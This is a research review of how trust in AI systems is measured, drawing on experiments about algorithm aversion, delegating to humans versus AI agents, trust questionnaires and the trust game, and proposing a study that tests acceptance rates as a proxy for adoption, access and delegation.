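In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and compared a human expert with an algorithm. Each option had an expected profit of either 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or made the investment automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The second experiment repeated the choice with a real pound to invest. In the third, the expert or the algorithm picked an online dating match with a stated accuracy of 75% or 95%.

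The table shows how far each advantage moved the average rating towards the option that offered it.

| Experiment | Better result | Final say for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.1 to 2.4 points | 0.5 to 0.7 points |
| Investment of a real pound | 1.9 to 2.0 points | No significant effect |
| Imagined dating service | 1.2 to 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

When money was at stake, people mostly chose the more profitable option. In dating, they cared more about having the final say. When the algorithm left the choice of date to them and the expert did not, the average rating was 5.55, clearly in favour of the algorithm. When only the expert left them the choice, it was 2.22. A study that described only the second situation to participants would have seemed to show strong distrust of algorithms in romance.

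Participants in the two investment experiments showed no significant overall preference for the human or the algorithm. Those in the dating experiment slightly preferred the human (an average of 3.5, where 4 is neutral). Schaap and colleagues take these results as a reason to stop treating algorithm aversion as a general phenomenon.

Participants in the experiments favoured results over control, but that ranking depends on the profit levels used. A profit of 21% is seven times a profit of 3%, and few people would give up the larger profit to keep a veto. Had the alternatives been 9% and 10%, participants might have preferred control. Giving up control was also a small loss, because the stake was a pound that the researchers had supplied. No participant could make the decision alone, because even the version with a final say began with someone else's recommendation. The experiments therefore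 show how people choose between delegates, but not whether they want to delegate at all.

This may be why the investment results differ so much from the reluctance that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (2023), participants also chose between two delegates, tying their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference about who earned them. After seeing a mistake, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human manager. They were slow to move to the algorithm, but the researchers attribute this to difficulty in telling skill from luck. So when investors cannot decide for themselves, they seem fairly indifferent between a person and a machine, as we would expect if much of the usual resistance is to giving up the decision.

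### Delegating to avoid a decision

Some people want to avoid making a decision, and they may prefer to give it to a machine. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked people to choose between two real donations. The default was $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, and the alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. The researchers carried out one in ten of the decisions.

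In two experiments, most people kept the decision themselves, but more delegated it when the delegate was an AI than when it was a human. In the first, with 800 people, mostly students, the figures were 17% for an AI and 6.75% for a human. In the second, with larger samples from Germany and the US, they were 27.8% and 18.3%.

Higher trust in the AI's judgement may be only part of the explanation. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, while only one of the 27 people who delegated to a human gave that reason. But Hüholt and Szech suspect that the belief in the AI's judgement was partly an excuse. In the second experiment, they told some participants that the donation was real and others that it was hypothetical. People who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at an average of 2.81 out of 5 when the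 donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate to a human rated the AI at an average of 2.47 in both cases.

The AI's ability was the same in all of these groups, and the researchers assigned people to them at random. Its rating seems to have risen because some people faced a real decision and could escape it by handing it to the AI. The effect is small, but it is the reverse of the usual assumption that trust leads people to delegate. People gave the ratings after choosing, so some who delegated may have talked themselves into trusting the AI.

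Delegation rates only partly fit the idea that people delegate to avoid responsibility. Making the donation real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, which is consistent with this idea. But it lowered delegation to a human from 20.7% to 15.9%, which Hüholt and Szech had not expected. People may hesitate to let a stranger decide where real money goes, or they may find it harder to convince themselves that a stranger would choose better.

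Delegators may also expect an AI to protect them from criticism. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people were more lenient towards someone whose delegate had failed if the delegate was a machine than if it was a human. This differs from the earlier finding that observers shift slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, perhaps because someone who follows advice still makes the final decision.

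Good manners could similarly affect delegation at work. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people who made advertisements with an AI agent delegated 17% more work to their partner and sent 18% fewer interpersonal messages than people paired with humans. Delegating to a program avoids the awkwardness of asking a colleague to do more than their share, so a higher rate of delegation to AI is weak evidence that people trust it more than their colleagues.

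### Measuring trust in a colleague

To compare trust in an AI with trust in a colleague, researchers need a measure that works for both. Research on organisations often starts with what people think of the colleague. Mayer et al. define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and name three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy: ability, which is skill in the relevant area; benevolence, which is caring about the truster's interests; and integrity, which is keeping to principles the truster accepts.

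Suppose the office manager is considering letting a new bookkeeper handle the payments. The manager might ask whether the bookkeeper can recognise a forged invoice (ability), would speak up about a mistake that could get the manager into trouble (benevolence), and would follow the firm's rules when nobody is checking (integrity). Questionnaires score these judgements separately because they matter for different tasks. For example, the manager might ask a brilliant accountant with doubtful integrity for advice but not trust them with the bank password.

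Favourable judgements do not guarantee that the manager will hand anything over. Nicole Gillespie's Behavioral Trust Inventory, a questionnaire for working relationships, directly measures willingness to rely on someone, for example by letting them handle an important matter on your behalf. It also measures willingness to disclose, such as by telling them about personal feelings or problems at work. A manager may be willing to do one but not the other. They may let the bookkeeper run the accounts without ever mentioning a divorce, or confide in an old friend who is too bad at arithmetic to be given the accounts.

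The part about reliance comes closest to delegation, but it has the same weakness as a menu without beliefs. Someone like Hana would score low on it with every colleague, no matter how capable she thought they were. Also asking about their ability, benevolence and integrity would show that her reluctance had little to do with them.

### The trust game

Economists often prefer to measure trust by watching people risk money. In the standard trust game, a sender receives an amount such as 10 dollars and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender sends 6 dollars, the receiver gets 18. If the receiver then returns 9, both gain, and the sender ends with 13 dollars. If the receiver keeps everything, the sender has only 4. The amount sent is the measure of trust.

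Critics object that people may send money for reasons other than trust. A generous sender may be glad that the stranger gets 18 dollars and expect nothing back. A sender who enjoys gambling may send more than a cautious one with the same expectations.

Researchers can estimate how much of the amount sent is due to generosity by adding a version of the game in which the receiver cannot return anything. If someone sends 6 dollars in the normal game and 2 in this version, about 4 dollars depend on the hope of a return. To account for attitudes to risk, researchers can offer the same person a lottery with the same chances and payoffs as the game. Someone who accepts the lottery but refuses to send money is probably reluctant to depend on another person, not just to take a risk. Without either check, the amount sent is as ambiguous a measure of trust as an acceptance rate.

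### What carries over to an AI

| Measure | What carries over to an AI | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | How well it does the task | Little, apart from how far success on one task predicts another |
| Integrity | Whether it keeps to its rules and instructions | Whether it can hold principles or only follow its developer's |
| Benevolence | Whether its developer designed it to serve the user | Whether it can care about anyone |
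| Willingness to rely | Letting it handle something important | Whether this is trust or only reliance |
| Willingness to disclose | Telling it something sensitive | Whether the confidence is in the system or the company behind it |
| Trust game | Risking money on what it does | Whether it can return a favour or betray anyone |

Ability is the easiest basis for trust to transfer from people to AI, and benevolence is the hardest. Irlenbusch cites Duran and Pozzi's argument that people can rely on something because it behaves regularly, while trust often involves expecting goodwill, shared norms and mutual obligations. On that view, a questionnaire can't measure an AI's benevolence, because the AI has none. Lee and See avoid this problem by asking about a machine's purpose, meaning what its designers intended it to do. A user can reasonably ask whether a shopping assistant serves the buyer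 or the shop without assuming it has feelings about either.

People may disclose information to an AI for reasons other than trust. If we judged trust by disclosure alone, we would conclude that the students Pal and colleagues interviewed trusted AI more than the teaching assistants they were too embarrassed to ask. Irlenbusch warns against treating disclosure as a sign of trust, because people share data out of inattention or competitive pressure, or because a consent screen makes them feel in control. A person may also confide in an AI without thinking about the company that stores the conversation.

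When the receiver in a trust game is an AI, the sender's generosity should matter less, because a program has no use for money unless it passes it on to someone. But if the program returns money with fixed odds, the game is little more than a lottery, so the amount sent would reflect the sender's expectations and taste for risk, not concern about betrayal.

An AI can also act for one of the players, which is closer to how people use AI. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) turned the trust game into a loan decision, which the lender could make personally or delegate to a human agent or an algorithm. Lenders were more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to the human. But borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated, especially to the algorithm, even though the monetary incentives were the same. Borrowers said the lender seemed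 to have put in little effort. A lender who expects this has good reason to decide personally, even if they fully trust the algorithm to choose borrowers.

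## Delegating whole tasks to AI agents at work

A lender who delegates a loan decision gets back one visible answer, while someone who delegates a whole task to an AI agent gets back the product of dozens of decisions, most of which they never see. For example, an office manager might ask an agent to prepare the month's supplier payments. The agent searches the firm's email for invoices, matches them to orders, writes to a supplier about a missing account number, decides that two similar invoices are duplicates, drafts the payments and writes a summary. The manager can read the agent's plan before it starts, watch its actions or check the finished payments, and may trust one of these but not another.

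The usual measures of reliance, agreement and switch rates, don't fit this situation because both are calculated from answers that the person could accept or reject. The manager never considered whether the two invoices were duplicates, and so neither accepted nor rejected the agent's decision about them.

The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as one output. Suppose a task has 30 steps, the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, a reviewer who never misjudges an output would accept 98% of individual steps but only 55% of finished tasks (0.98³⁰).

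### Judging the plan, the actions and the result

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked people separately, at the planning and execution stages, whether they trusted an AI agent to produce a correct outcome. The 248 online participants used the agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Some could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions, and others could do both or neither. Participants earned five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

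Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left a transaction out.

People who could not edit the plans trusted flawed and correct plans equally often, 87% of the time. Across all participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and trust in it was only 0.06. He et al. suggest that the flawed plans seemed trustworthy because they were clearly structured and covered most of the task's requirements.

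| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted the unedited plan | Correct results when the agent worked alone | Correct results when people could edit the plan and correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 85% | 98% | 90% |
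| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

The plan's quality did not reliably predict the result. In the credit card task, He and colleagues count everyone who trusted the plan as mistaken, but the agent working alone got the task right 78% of the time, so trusting it to produce a correct outcome was reasonable. In the Japan trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that broke the user's requirements. About six in ten people who got a wrong itinerary from the agent working alone still trusted the execution.

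Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could correct actions, 114 did so at least once. Editing slightly improved the currency plan but made all three correct plans worse on average. It did not make people better at judging which plans to trust. The groups also reported similar overall trust in the agent. A company that counted corrections as distrust would have found plenty of distrust in some groups and none in others, because only some groups could make corrections.

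Participants had little at stake. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the error rates in the table are out of date. But a better agent's plans are not necessarily easier to judge, because people may check less carefully when flaws are rare.

### Twenty professionals and one agent

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* reports a study of a more substantial task. Twenty professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering, used the same AI coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task was a test that a company had used to hire data scientists. Each participant had 30 minutes and described their thinking aloud as they worked.

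The data did not record who had left, so participants had to create a substitute for that information. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task in a single prompt, it made a circular model. For example, it might label employees as leavers because they worked long hours, then train a model to predict leaving from those same hours. Such a model appears to be about 90% accurate or better because it has learned the agent's own rule, but this accuracy doesn't show whether it can predict who really leaves.

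The researchers scored each participant's work for completeness and validity, and tested how well participants understood what they had produced. They also rated each person's involvement on a five-level scale, from letting the agent handle everything to being continuously involved. Participants had used the same scale beforehand to describe the role AI agents could play in their usual work.

What people said about delegating was only weakly related to what they did. The 12 participants with less expertise in data science were, on average, about one level less involved than they had said they would be, and none was more involved than they had said. One senior designer, who had described a role in which the human leads, sent the agent only two prompts, one asking for a plan to fulfil the whole assignment and the other asking whether the result met the requirements.

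Participants may have described themselves accurately, because the question was about their usual work and this task was unfamiliar to many of them. One data scientist said they read only the agent's summaries in daily work but would start with more manual work on an unfamiliar dataset.

People who were more involved tended to finish less of the work (a correlation of −0.59) but understand it better (0.73). Two designers handed in complete work but scored zero for understanding, while one data scientist got full marks for understanding and completed an eighth of the task.

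The researchers also say that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. The table groups participants by how they built the model. Trust is their average answer to four questions about trusting AI and feeling comfortable delegating to it, on a scale where 0 is the average for all 20 participants.

| How they built the model | People | Average trust | Work completed | Validity |
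|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left it to the agent | 13 | −0.21 | 68% | 52% |
| Steered the agent themselves | 6 | 0.68 | 27% | 62% |
| Refused to build one | 1 | −1.30 | 0% | Not scored |

The validity gap between the first two groups is ten percentage points. The researchers did test a similar gap, between people who understood their work well (62%) and those who did not (51%), and it was not significant. Expertise also gave limited protection. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 made a circular one without noticing, including four experts.

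Participants who reported more trust before the task were more confident in their output afterwards (correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with how they had used AI (0.53). But trust did not correlate significantly with the completeness or validity of their work.

Participants who trusted AI more also tended to delegate less, the opposite of what we would expect if trust led people to delegate. The three most trusting participants all steered the agent themselves, while two of the three least trusting let it work on its own. Expertise is a likely reason, since five of the six people who steered the agent were experts, and experts tended to trust AI more. Many of the others did not know enough to direct the agent, including the least trusting participant, who was frustrated at having to depend on its judgement. An employer who took delegation as a sign of trust would have wrongly concluded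 that the people who delegated trusted AI more than those who steered.

These results are suggestive at best, because the study covered only 20 people from one company, doing one task with one agent. With so few people, a correlation of −0.59 is consistent with a true value from about −0.2 to −0.8. The correlation between trust and completeness had to be about 0.44 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The time limit probably strengthened the trade-off between finishing the work and understanding it, since job applicants had several days for the same test.

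### Expectations that carry over from other tasks

People who cannot judge an agent's individual steps have to rely on their expectations of it, which they may have formed on a different kind of task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people carry expectations over from one kind of task to another.

Biswas and colleagues use "delegation" in a narrower sense. Across 7,200 trials, 240 people chose whether to answer a question themselves or let an AI answer it, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. This resembles the design Miller recommends, but each choice still concerns only one answer. Biswas and colleagues distinguish it from longer work in which people keep steering and editing. Comparing the study's delegation rates with those of the 20 professionals would mean comparing choices about single questions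 with how people handled half an hour's work.

Each participant did ten trials on each of three tasks, in varying order. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants estimated its chance of being right before each task and again after every trial.

People who finished one task with an estimate of the AI's accuracy ten percentage points higher began the next with an estimate about three to four points higher. Once the researchers accounted for people's estimates, the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task made no significant difference. This shows that beliefs about accuracy carry over between tasks, but not that trust does. The effect was 4.3 points in one analysis and 3.0 in another that allowed for lasting differences between people, so the higher figure may partly reflect optimistic people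 who gave high estimates throughout.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Outside the experiment, some carry-over may be sensible, since a system that writes well may also be better than average at planning. Carry-over becomes a problem when, for example, someone gives an agent access to the firm's accounts mainly because it corrects grammar well.

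Participants were also slow to revise their estimates. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from eight earlier answers. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, one more correct answer should raise the estimate to (8 × 0.6 + 1) / 9, or about 64%. Participants moved only about half as far, which in this example would be to about 62%. They saw the correct answer after every trial, whereas someone who delegates one large task a month gets far less feedback, so a mistaken expectation could last much longer.

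Even the choice to let the AI give a single answer depended on people's self-confidence as well as their expectations of the AI. A ten-point increase in their estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, while a ten-point increase in self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14%.

### Trust in an agent, a person and a team

At work, the alternative to an AI agent is often a colleague, or a colleague working with an agent. The survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also asked people to rate their trust in each of these three options. Each respondent considered nine scenarios, one from each area of life, giving 2,601 sets of ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human-AI team.

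Trust in the agent was highest for learning (3.33) and travel (3.32), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (2.49). Each additional point of trust was associated with an increase of about half a point in how much of the task people wanted the AI to do, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it).

The higher ratings for human workers do not show that people would rather delegate to them. Participants in experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human. Those experiments involved different people and tasks from the ratings, so the results may not conflict. Someone can also trust a colleague more than an agent and still prefer to give the agent the work.

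The ratings for teams are harder to interpret because some respondents may have imagined an expert checking the AI's work, while others may have imagined doing the task together with the AI. The researchers asked separately how much the respondent and the AI would need to collaborate. The answers were not independently linked to how much of the task people wanted the AI to do, so wanting to stay involved did not mean wanting the AI to do less.

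One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". People explicitly asked to keep a choice, a veto or the final decision in only 8.8% of the written answers. This probably underestimates how many people wanted such control, because respondents were asked more generally how the AI should do the task. People may also assume that an agent will check with them before doing anything final.

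### Regret after a successful task

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found that people can regret handing a task to an agent even when it does the task well. Twenty computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The tasks used files and an email account that belonged to the study. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

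| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write an email to a professor and send it | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which users feel when an agent does something they would not have authorised, even if the agent does it competently. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

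The researchers suggest that trust fell because an email reaches another person and cannot be taken back. High stakes alone did not lower trust. Submitting the wrong assignment could have cost a student marks, but the agent only checked the files and left the student to submit them. But the email task differed from the others in several ways. Students also rated it the least successful, so disappointment with the result may partly explain the lower trust.

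One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. A log of that session would contain an instruction to send followed by a sent email, and would look like a complete and successful hand-over, even though the student had intended to delegate less than the instruction covered.

### What a log can show about trust

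Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, used logs to study when people delegate. They built a website management program and had 73 undergraduates use it for 16 short tasks, such as editing a profile or deleting a user. One group of 23 worked only with menus and forms. A second group of 25 could also ask an AI assistant to carry out each task, and a third group of 25 was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

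The logs contained little evidence that people used the assistant less for riskier operations, although the researchers had expected them to. In the two groups with an assistant, people sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting records, 0.39 when looking something up, 0.35 when creating records and 0.25 when changing them. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.09). However, the records existed only for the study, so deleting the wrong one would have had little consequence for the students.

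Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use of the assistant. Even in the group told to rely on it, some people used it for many tasks and others hardly at all. Dizon and colleagues suggest that people may differ in a stable tendency to trust machines, but they did not measure trust, and they describe their count as a proxy for reliance. A preference for typing over clicking could produce the same pattern.

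The number of messages a person sends is an imperfect measure of delegation, because a request that the assistant misunderstands may take four messages instead of one. Someone who is struggling with the assistant could therefore appear to rely on it more than someone whose requests succeed the first time.

Other logs record the hand-over, for example when the office manager tells the agent to prepare the month's payments. The entry shows that the manager let the agent start that task at that time, with the permissions it had. Like an accepted output, it is also reasonable evidence of trust if the manager chose freely, had something to lose and had no easy way to check the work. It doesn't show how the manager would treat a different task or wider permissions.

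The log may also record whether the manager opened the finished payments, changed any of them or took the task back halfway through. These entries help show how the manager supervised the agent, but they are as ambiguous as the interruptions by experienced Claude Code users. A manager who releases the payments without opening them may be confident in the agent or may have a deadline in ten minutes.

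A missing hand-over is even weaker evidence. Suppose the manager delegates the payments every month from January to November and prepares them personally in December. The manager may have lost trust in the agent after finding a serious error in November's payments. But the log would be the same if the manager had wanted to understand the accounts before an audit, had a quiet week, or preferred to keep control, which people will sometimes pay for.

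## Choosing a measure that fits the decision

The log cannot show why the office manager prepared December's payments personally, or whether the firm's staff would keep the tool, let it send money or hand it the whole monthly job. Researchers can test these three decisions by offering people a small version of each, with something at stake, and recording what they choose. The table lists measures of this kind, with the switch rate for comparison.

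| Decision | Measure | Procedure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one output | Switch rate | People answer, see the AI's answer and may change their own | The AI's influence on single answers | It covers only answers that people have seen |
| Adopt a tool | Binding choice | People choose the tool or an alternative for a run of cases before seeing its answers | Which of the two they prefer | The result depends on the alternative |
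| Adopt a tool | Willingness to pay | People give up some of their own money to get the tool | How strongly they prefer it | Badly chosen prices distort the result |
| Adopt a tool | Continued use after an error | Everyone sees the same mistake, then keeps or drops the tool | Whether the preference survives bad news | Habit also keeps people using a tool |
| Grant access | Scope and duration | People choose what the tool may do with real money or data, and for how long | The risk they will accept | Convenience and misunderstanding also widen access |
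| Grant access | Revocation | Researchers record whether and when people withdraw permission | Whether they go on accepting the risk | People may forget that the permission is active |
| Delegate a task | Price of control | People choose between deciding and delegating at a range of payments | What it takes for them to give up the decision | It mixes trust with the wish to decide, unless researchers also ask about beliefs |
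| Delegate a task | Checking afterwards | People may inspect the finished work at a small cost in time | How much they doubt the result | Workload and boredom also affect checking |

### Adoption: choices, prices and mistakes

A binding choice is the simplest way to measure adoption. Dietvorst and colleagues used one when they had people choose whether their own forecasts or a model's would determine their bonus. Such a choice doesn't show how strongly someone prefers the tool, but asking them to pay for it can.

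Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, measured what people would pay for better recommendations. The 298 participants chose from lists of lotteries that paid 0, 5 or 10 dollars. The better algorithm ordered the lotteries to suit each participant's attitude to risk, while the platform's algorithm also favoured lotteries that would cost the platform less. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds without knowing how either worked. On average, the lotteries they chose with the better algorithm were worth 72 cents more.

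Participants then received a dollar and set the chance that each algorithm would supply their lists for ten more rounds. An even chance was free, and each percentage point towards either algorithm cost two cents, so certainty cost the whole dollar. Sixty people paid nothing, 150 paid for the better algorithm and 88 paid for the platform's algorithm. The average payment was 13 cents, counting payments for the platform's algorithm as negative. Payments rose by only about 15 cents for each extra dollar a person had gained from the better algorithm, and Schleef concludes that people underestimated the benefit.

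The prices in the experiment weaken this conclusion. Spending the full dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%, and only one of the last ten rounds counted towards the bonus. For someone who gained the average 72 cents from the better algorithm, the extra chance was worth 0.5 × 0.72 = 36 cents. A person who cared only about expected earnings should have paid nothing unless the better algorithm gained them more than two dollars. People may therefore have paid little because the price was too high, even if they saw the benefit.

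The experiment shows that many people will pay to influence which algorithm they use before they see its next recommendations. A menu of prices, like the one economists use to study delegation, would give a better estimate of how much they will pay. Researchers would also need trust ratings, which Schleef does not report, to find out whether people who trust an algorithm more will pay more for it.

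Researchers who measure continued use after a mistake have to decide when the tool makes it. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed the methods of 83 papers in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* They warn that the effect of an early mistake on trust is unlikely to fade, and that a late one can distort trust ratings because of how people remember the session. A mistake near the middle avoids both problems. Some participants should see no mistake, because a few people will stop using any tool after a while.

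### Access: permission with real money

Suppose researchers give each participant an account with 20 dollars, which an AI tool uses to pay small bills. Participants keep whatever is left, so a wrong payment costs them real money. They choose how much the tool may spend without asking (nothing, 1, 5 or 20 dollars) and for how long (one payment, one day or one week). The researchers then record whether participants withdraw this permission and, if so, whether they do it before or after a mistake.

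Researchers should report the amount and duration of a permission separately, because a single permission score could make people with different concerns look the same. Someone who allows 20 dollars for one payment may doubt that the tool will stay reliable, while someone who allows 1 dollar for a week may expect frequent small mistakes.

The design also has to account for other reasons people grant access. The settings should have no default, so that everyone has to choose. Participants should explain what the tool could do under the permission they chose, because some will have misunderstood it. Researchers can make approval quick for half of the participants and slow for the other half. If people in the slow group let the tool spend much more, they are doing so partly to avoid the effort of approving. A daily reminder that the permission is active would help separate people who chose to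 keep it from people who forgot about it.

Staking 20 dollars from a researcher risks much less than giving an AI access to a firm's bank account. People may also risk money they have just received more freely than their savings. The amounts people stake are therefore better for comparing people or tools than for predicting what someone would allow at work.

### Delegation: the price and the checking

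*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) identifies 30 ways researchers have measured trust in automation and describes delegation as a strong indication of trust. Refusing to delegate is weaker evidence of distrust, so a better measure than a single offer to delegate is the price of control, calculated using people's own estimates of accuracy.

What people do after delegating a task gives further evidence of their trust. Someone who delegates in return for almost nothing but then inspects every step is still supervising the work. Kohn and colleagues treat such checking as a sign of distrust. Checking should take some time or effort, since people may otherwise check everything. In one experiment Kohn and colleagues cite, each check added a 30-second delay. But checking may fall when people are busy, and some evidence suggests it rises when they have too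 little to do.

Researchers can also measure checking by tracking where people look. The NASA-sponsored study *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which automation handled a system-monitoring task. It separated trust in the automation's performance (how well it works), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). People who reported more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often. The study found no such link for trust in process or purpose.

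Eye movements may therefore help show whether someone expects a payments agent to copy account numbers correctly. They would be a poor way to find out whether someone suspects a shopping assistant of favouring the shop, because that suspicion is about the assistant's purpose.

The link between trust and behavior is also hard to interpret when both change over time. *Automation to autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) found that trust rose with repeated exposure while attention to the automated system fell. People may have paid less attention because they trusted the system more, or because they were bored.

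People who trust a system more may also look at its displays more. In *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust*, 34 people used a simulated car that could drive itself but sometimes handed back control. Those who trusted the car more looked longer and more often at displays inside it, especially in the area around a tablet. A driver who watches a tablet may trust the car enough to stop watching the road, so researchers have to decide in advance which glances count as checking. With the payments agent, they could avoid this problem by counting how many finished payments the manager compares with the invoices.

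### What a sound trust study needs

People have to be vulnerable for their choices to reveal trust, but many studies put little at risk. Vereschak and colleagues found that 12 of the studies they reviewed involved no vulnerability. Only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies had real consequences, such as a lost bonus or a tedious wait. Most used imaginary consequences, which participants may not take seriously. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated the situation's credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

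A study also needs to define trust so that readers can judge whether its measure fits the definition. Only 22 of the 83 papers did so. Vereschak and colleagues suggest calling acceptance and similar behaviours "trust-related behavioral measures" to distinguish them from trust. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behaviour with a questionnaire to help separate the effect of trust from that of other influences, such as workload.

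The questionnaire needs testing. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) found 62 questionnaires on trust in automation, robots and computers. The developers had reported no test of reliability or validity for about a quarter of them, and only Cronbach's alpha for another quarter. Cronbach's alpha reflects how consistently people answer the questions on a scale, but they can answer consistently even if the questions measure something other than trust.

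Researchers often weaken a tested questionnaire by changing it. Of the 32 papers in Vereschak and colleagues' review that used questionnaires with several questions, 19 altered an existing one. Eight of those did not say how, and none tested whether the new version still worked.

The right length for a trust questionnaire depends on how often people have to answer it. For repeated use during a task, Razin and Feigh consider a short scale by Stephanie Merritt a reasonable choice, though they want more tests of it. For use before and after a task, they recommend a 39-question questionnaire by Harrison McKnight and colleagues, which covers more of the beliefs behind trust.

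Ratings of general trust predict people's stated intention to use a system. Across seven sources, Razin and Feigh found a partial correlation of 0.63 between the two, after adjusting for publication bias. A partial correlation measures the link that remains after accounting for other factors. But the strength of the link varied widely between sources, and both measures were self-reported, so a habit of giving high or low answers could have raised the correlation. Intending to use a tool also differs from deciding to pay for it or give it access to an account.

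### A direct test of the proxy

None of the studies described so far measured adoption, access, delegation and reliance on individual outputs in the same people using the same AI system. A study that did so could test directly whether reliance on individual outputs is a good proxy for the other decisions.

About 700 people would process invoices with an AI tool, after ten practice cases that show how well it performs. Each person would then provide five measures:

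- a trust rating on a tested questionnaire
- a switch rate from two-step trials, with about 40 disagreements per person
- a binding choice between the tool and their own work for the next 20 invoices
- a permission choice, using the 20-dollar account
- a price for delegating a month's payments, from a menu of offers.

They would also estimate how often they and the tool are right. Nobody would learn the results until the end, so a bad result in one part could not affect the answers in another. The researchers would then carry out one randomly selected decision for real.

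The order of the measures has to vary because one measure can influence the next. Someone who has just accepted 30 answers may adopt the tool to be consistent. Razin and Feigh warn that even asking about trust can make people suspicious. Ten carefully chosen orders are enough for each measure to appear equally often in each position and to follow every other measure equally often. Half the participants would then complete the switching trials before any given choice and half after it, so researchers could see whether the order mattered.

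The researchers would use half of the participants to build a formula that predicts each choice, then test it on the other half, because a formula with many measures can fit the people it came from by chance and fail with anyone else. For each choice, they would compare three predictions. The first gives everyone the average probability, the second uses only output-level reliance, and the third adds the other measures.

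Prediction error is the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the person adopted the tool and 0 if not. The table shows three hypothetical results for adoption, with participants divided into four equal groups by high or low reliance and high or low trust ratings.

| | Reliance is a good proxy | Reliance helps | Reliance is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters with high reliance and high ratings | 90% | 90% | 90% |
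| Adopters with high reliance and low ratings | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Adopters with low reliance and high ratings | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Adopters with low reliance and low ratings | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Error using only the average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error using reliance | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Error using reliance and ratings | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

In the middle column, people with high reliance are more than twice as likely to adopt the tool (70% compared with 30%), but reliance reduces the prediction error by only 16%. Adding the rating doubles that reduction. A company could easily present the difference in adoption alone as proof that acceptance measures trust.

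Reliance on individual outputs would pass the test as a proxy if it predicted adoption, access and delegation in new participants, and if adding the other measures improved the predictions by less than a margin set in advance. A second study with a different tool should then give the same result. If reliance predicted only adoption, companies could use it to forecast adoption but not how much access their customers would accept.

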